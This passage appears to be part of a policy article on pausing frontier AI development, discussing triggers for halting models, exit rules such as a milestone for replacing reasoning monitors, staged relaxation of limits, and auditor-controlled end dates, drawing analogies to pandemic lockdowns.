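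Governments can also begin with steps that are useful under many assumptions. In the capability-planning pilot, preparing institutions and arranging joint international action ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested. If a larger study confirms this, governments could start on both before settling how dangerous AI is. But when the team counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis on their own, preparing institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios. Even if governments agree on preparation, they will still need a trigger for halting a model and somebody with the authority to enforce the halt.

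### When may work resume?

Pachocki's proposal includes part of an exit rule. Developers would stay above the agreed loss until they reached a specific milestone, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. As with Australia's vaccination targets, progress towards the milestone would also make it safer to continue. But companies could argue for months about whether a new monitor was good enough, whereas a vaccination rate is easy to measure. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't say who would decide.

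Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep finding better training methods while a limit was in force, and that companies could use them all at once when it ended. A lockdown has a similar weakness if almost everybody is still susceptible when it ends. They would prefer to limit research on training methods as well, but they still expect the delay to be worthwhile unless the later surge in AI progress outweighs the time gained.

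Relaxing the limit in stages, as Britain did with its restrictions in 2021, would reduce the surge. AI developers could lower the permitted loss a little at a time, and outside evaluators could test the new models before each further reduction.

A fixed end date is simpler and suits a short wait that costs a company little. The wait can expire automatically unless the auditor publishes a specific reason to extend it. For a model that has reached a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level, the developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate, and work should resume only when an outside body agrees. Companies will find that much harder to accept, which is a reason to write it into law before any developer is waiting for permission to resume work on a particular model.
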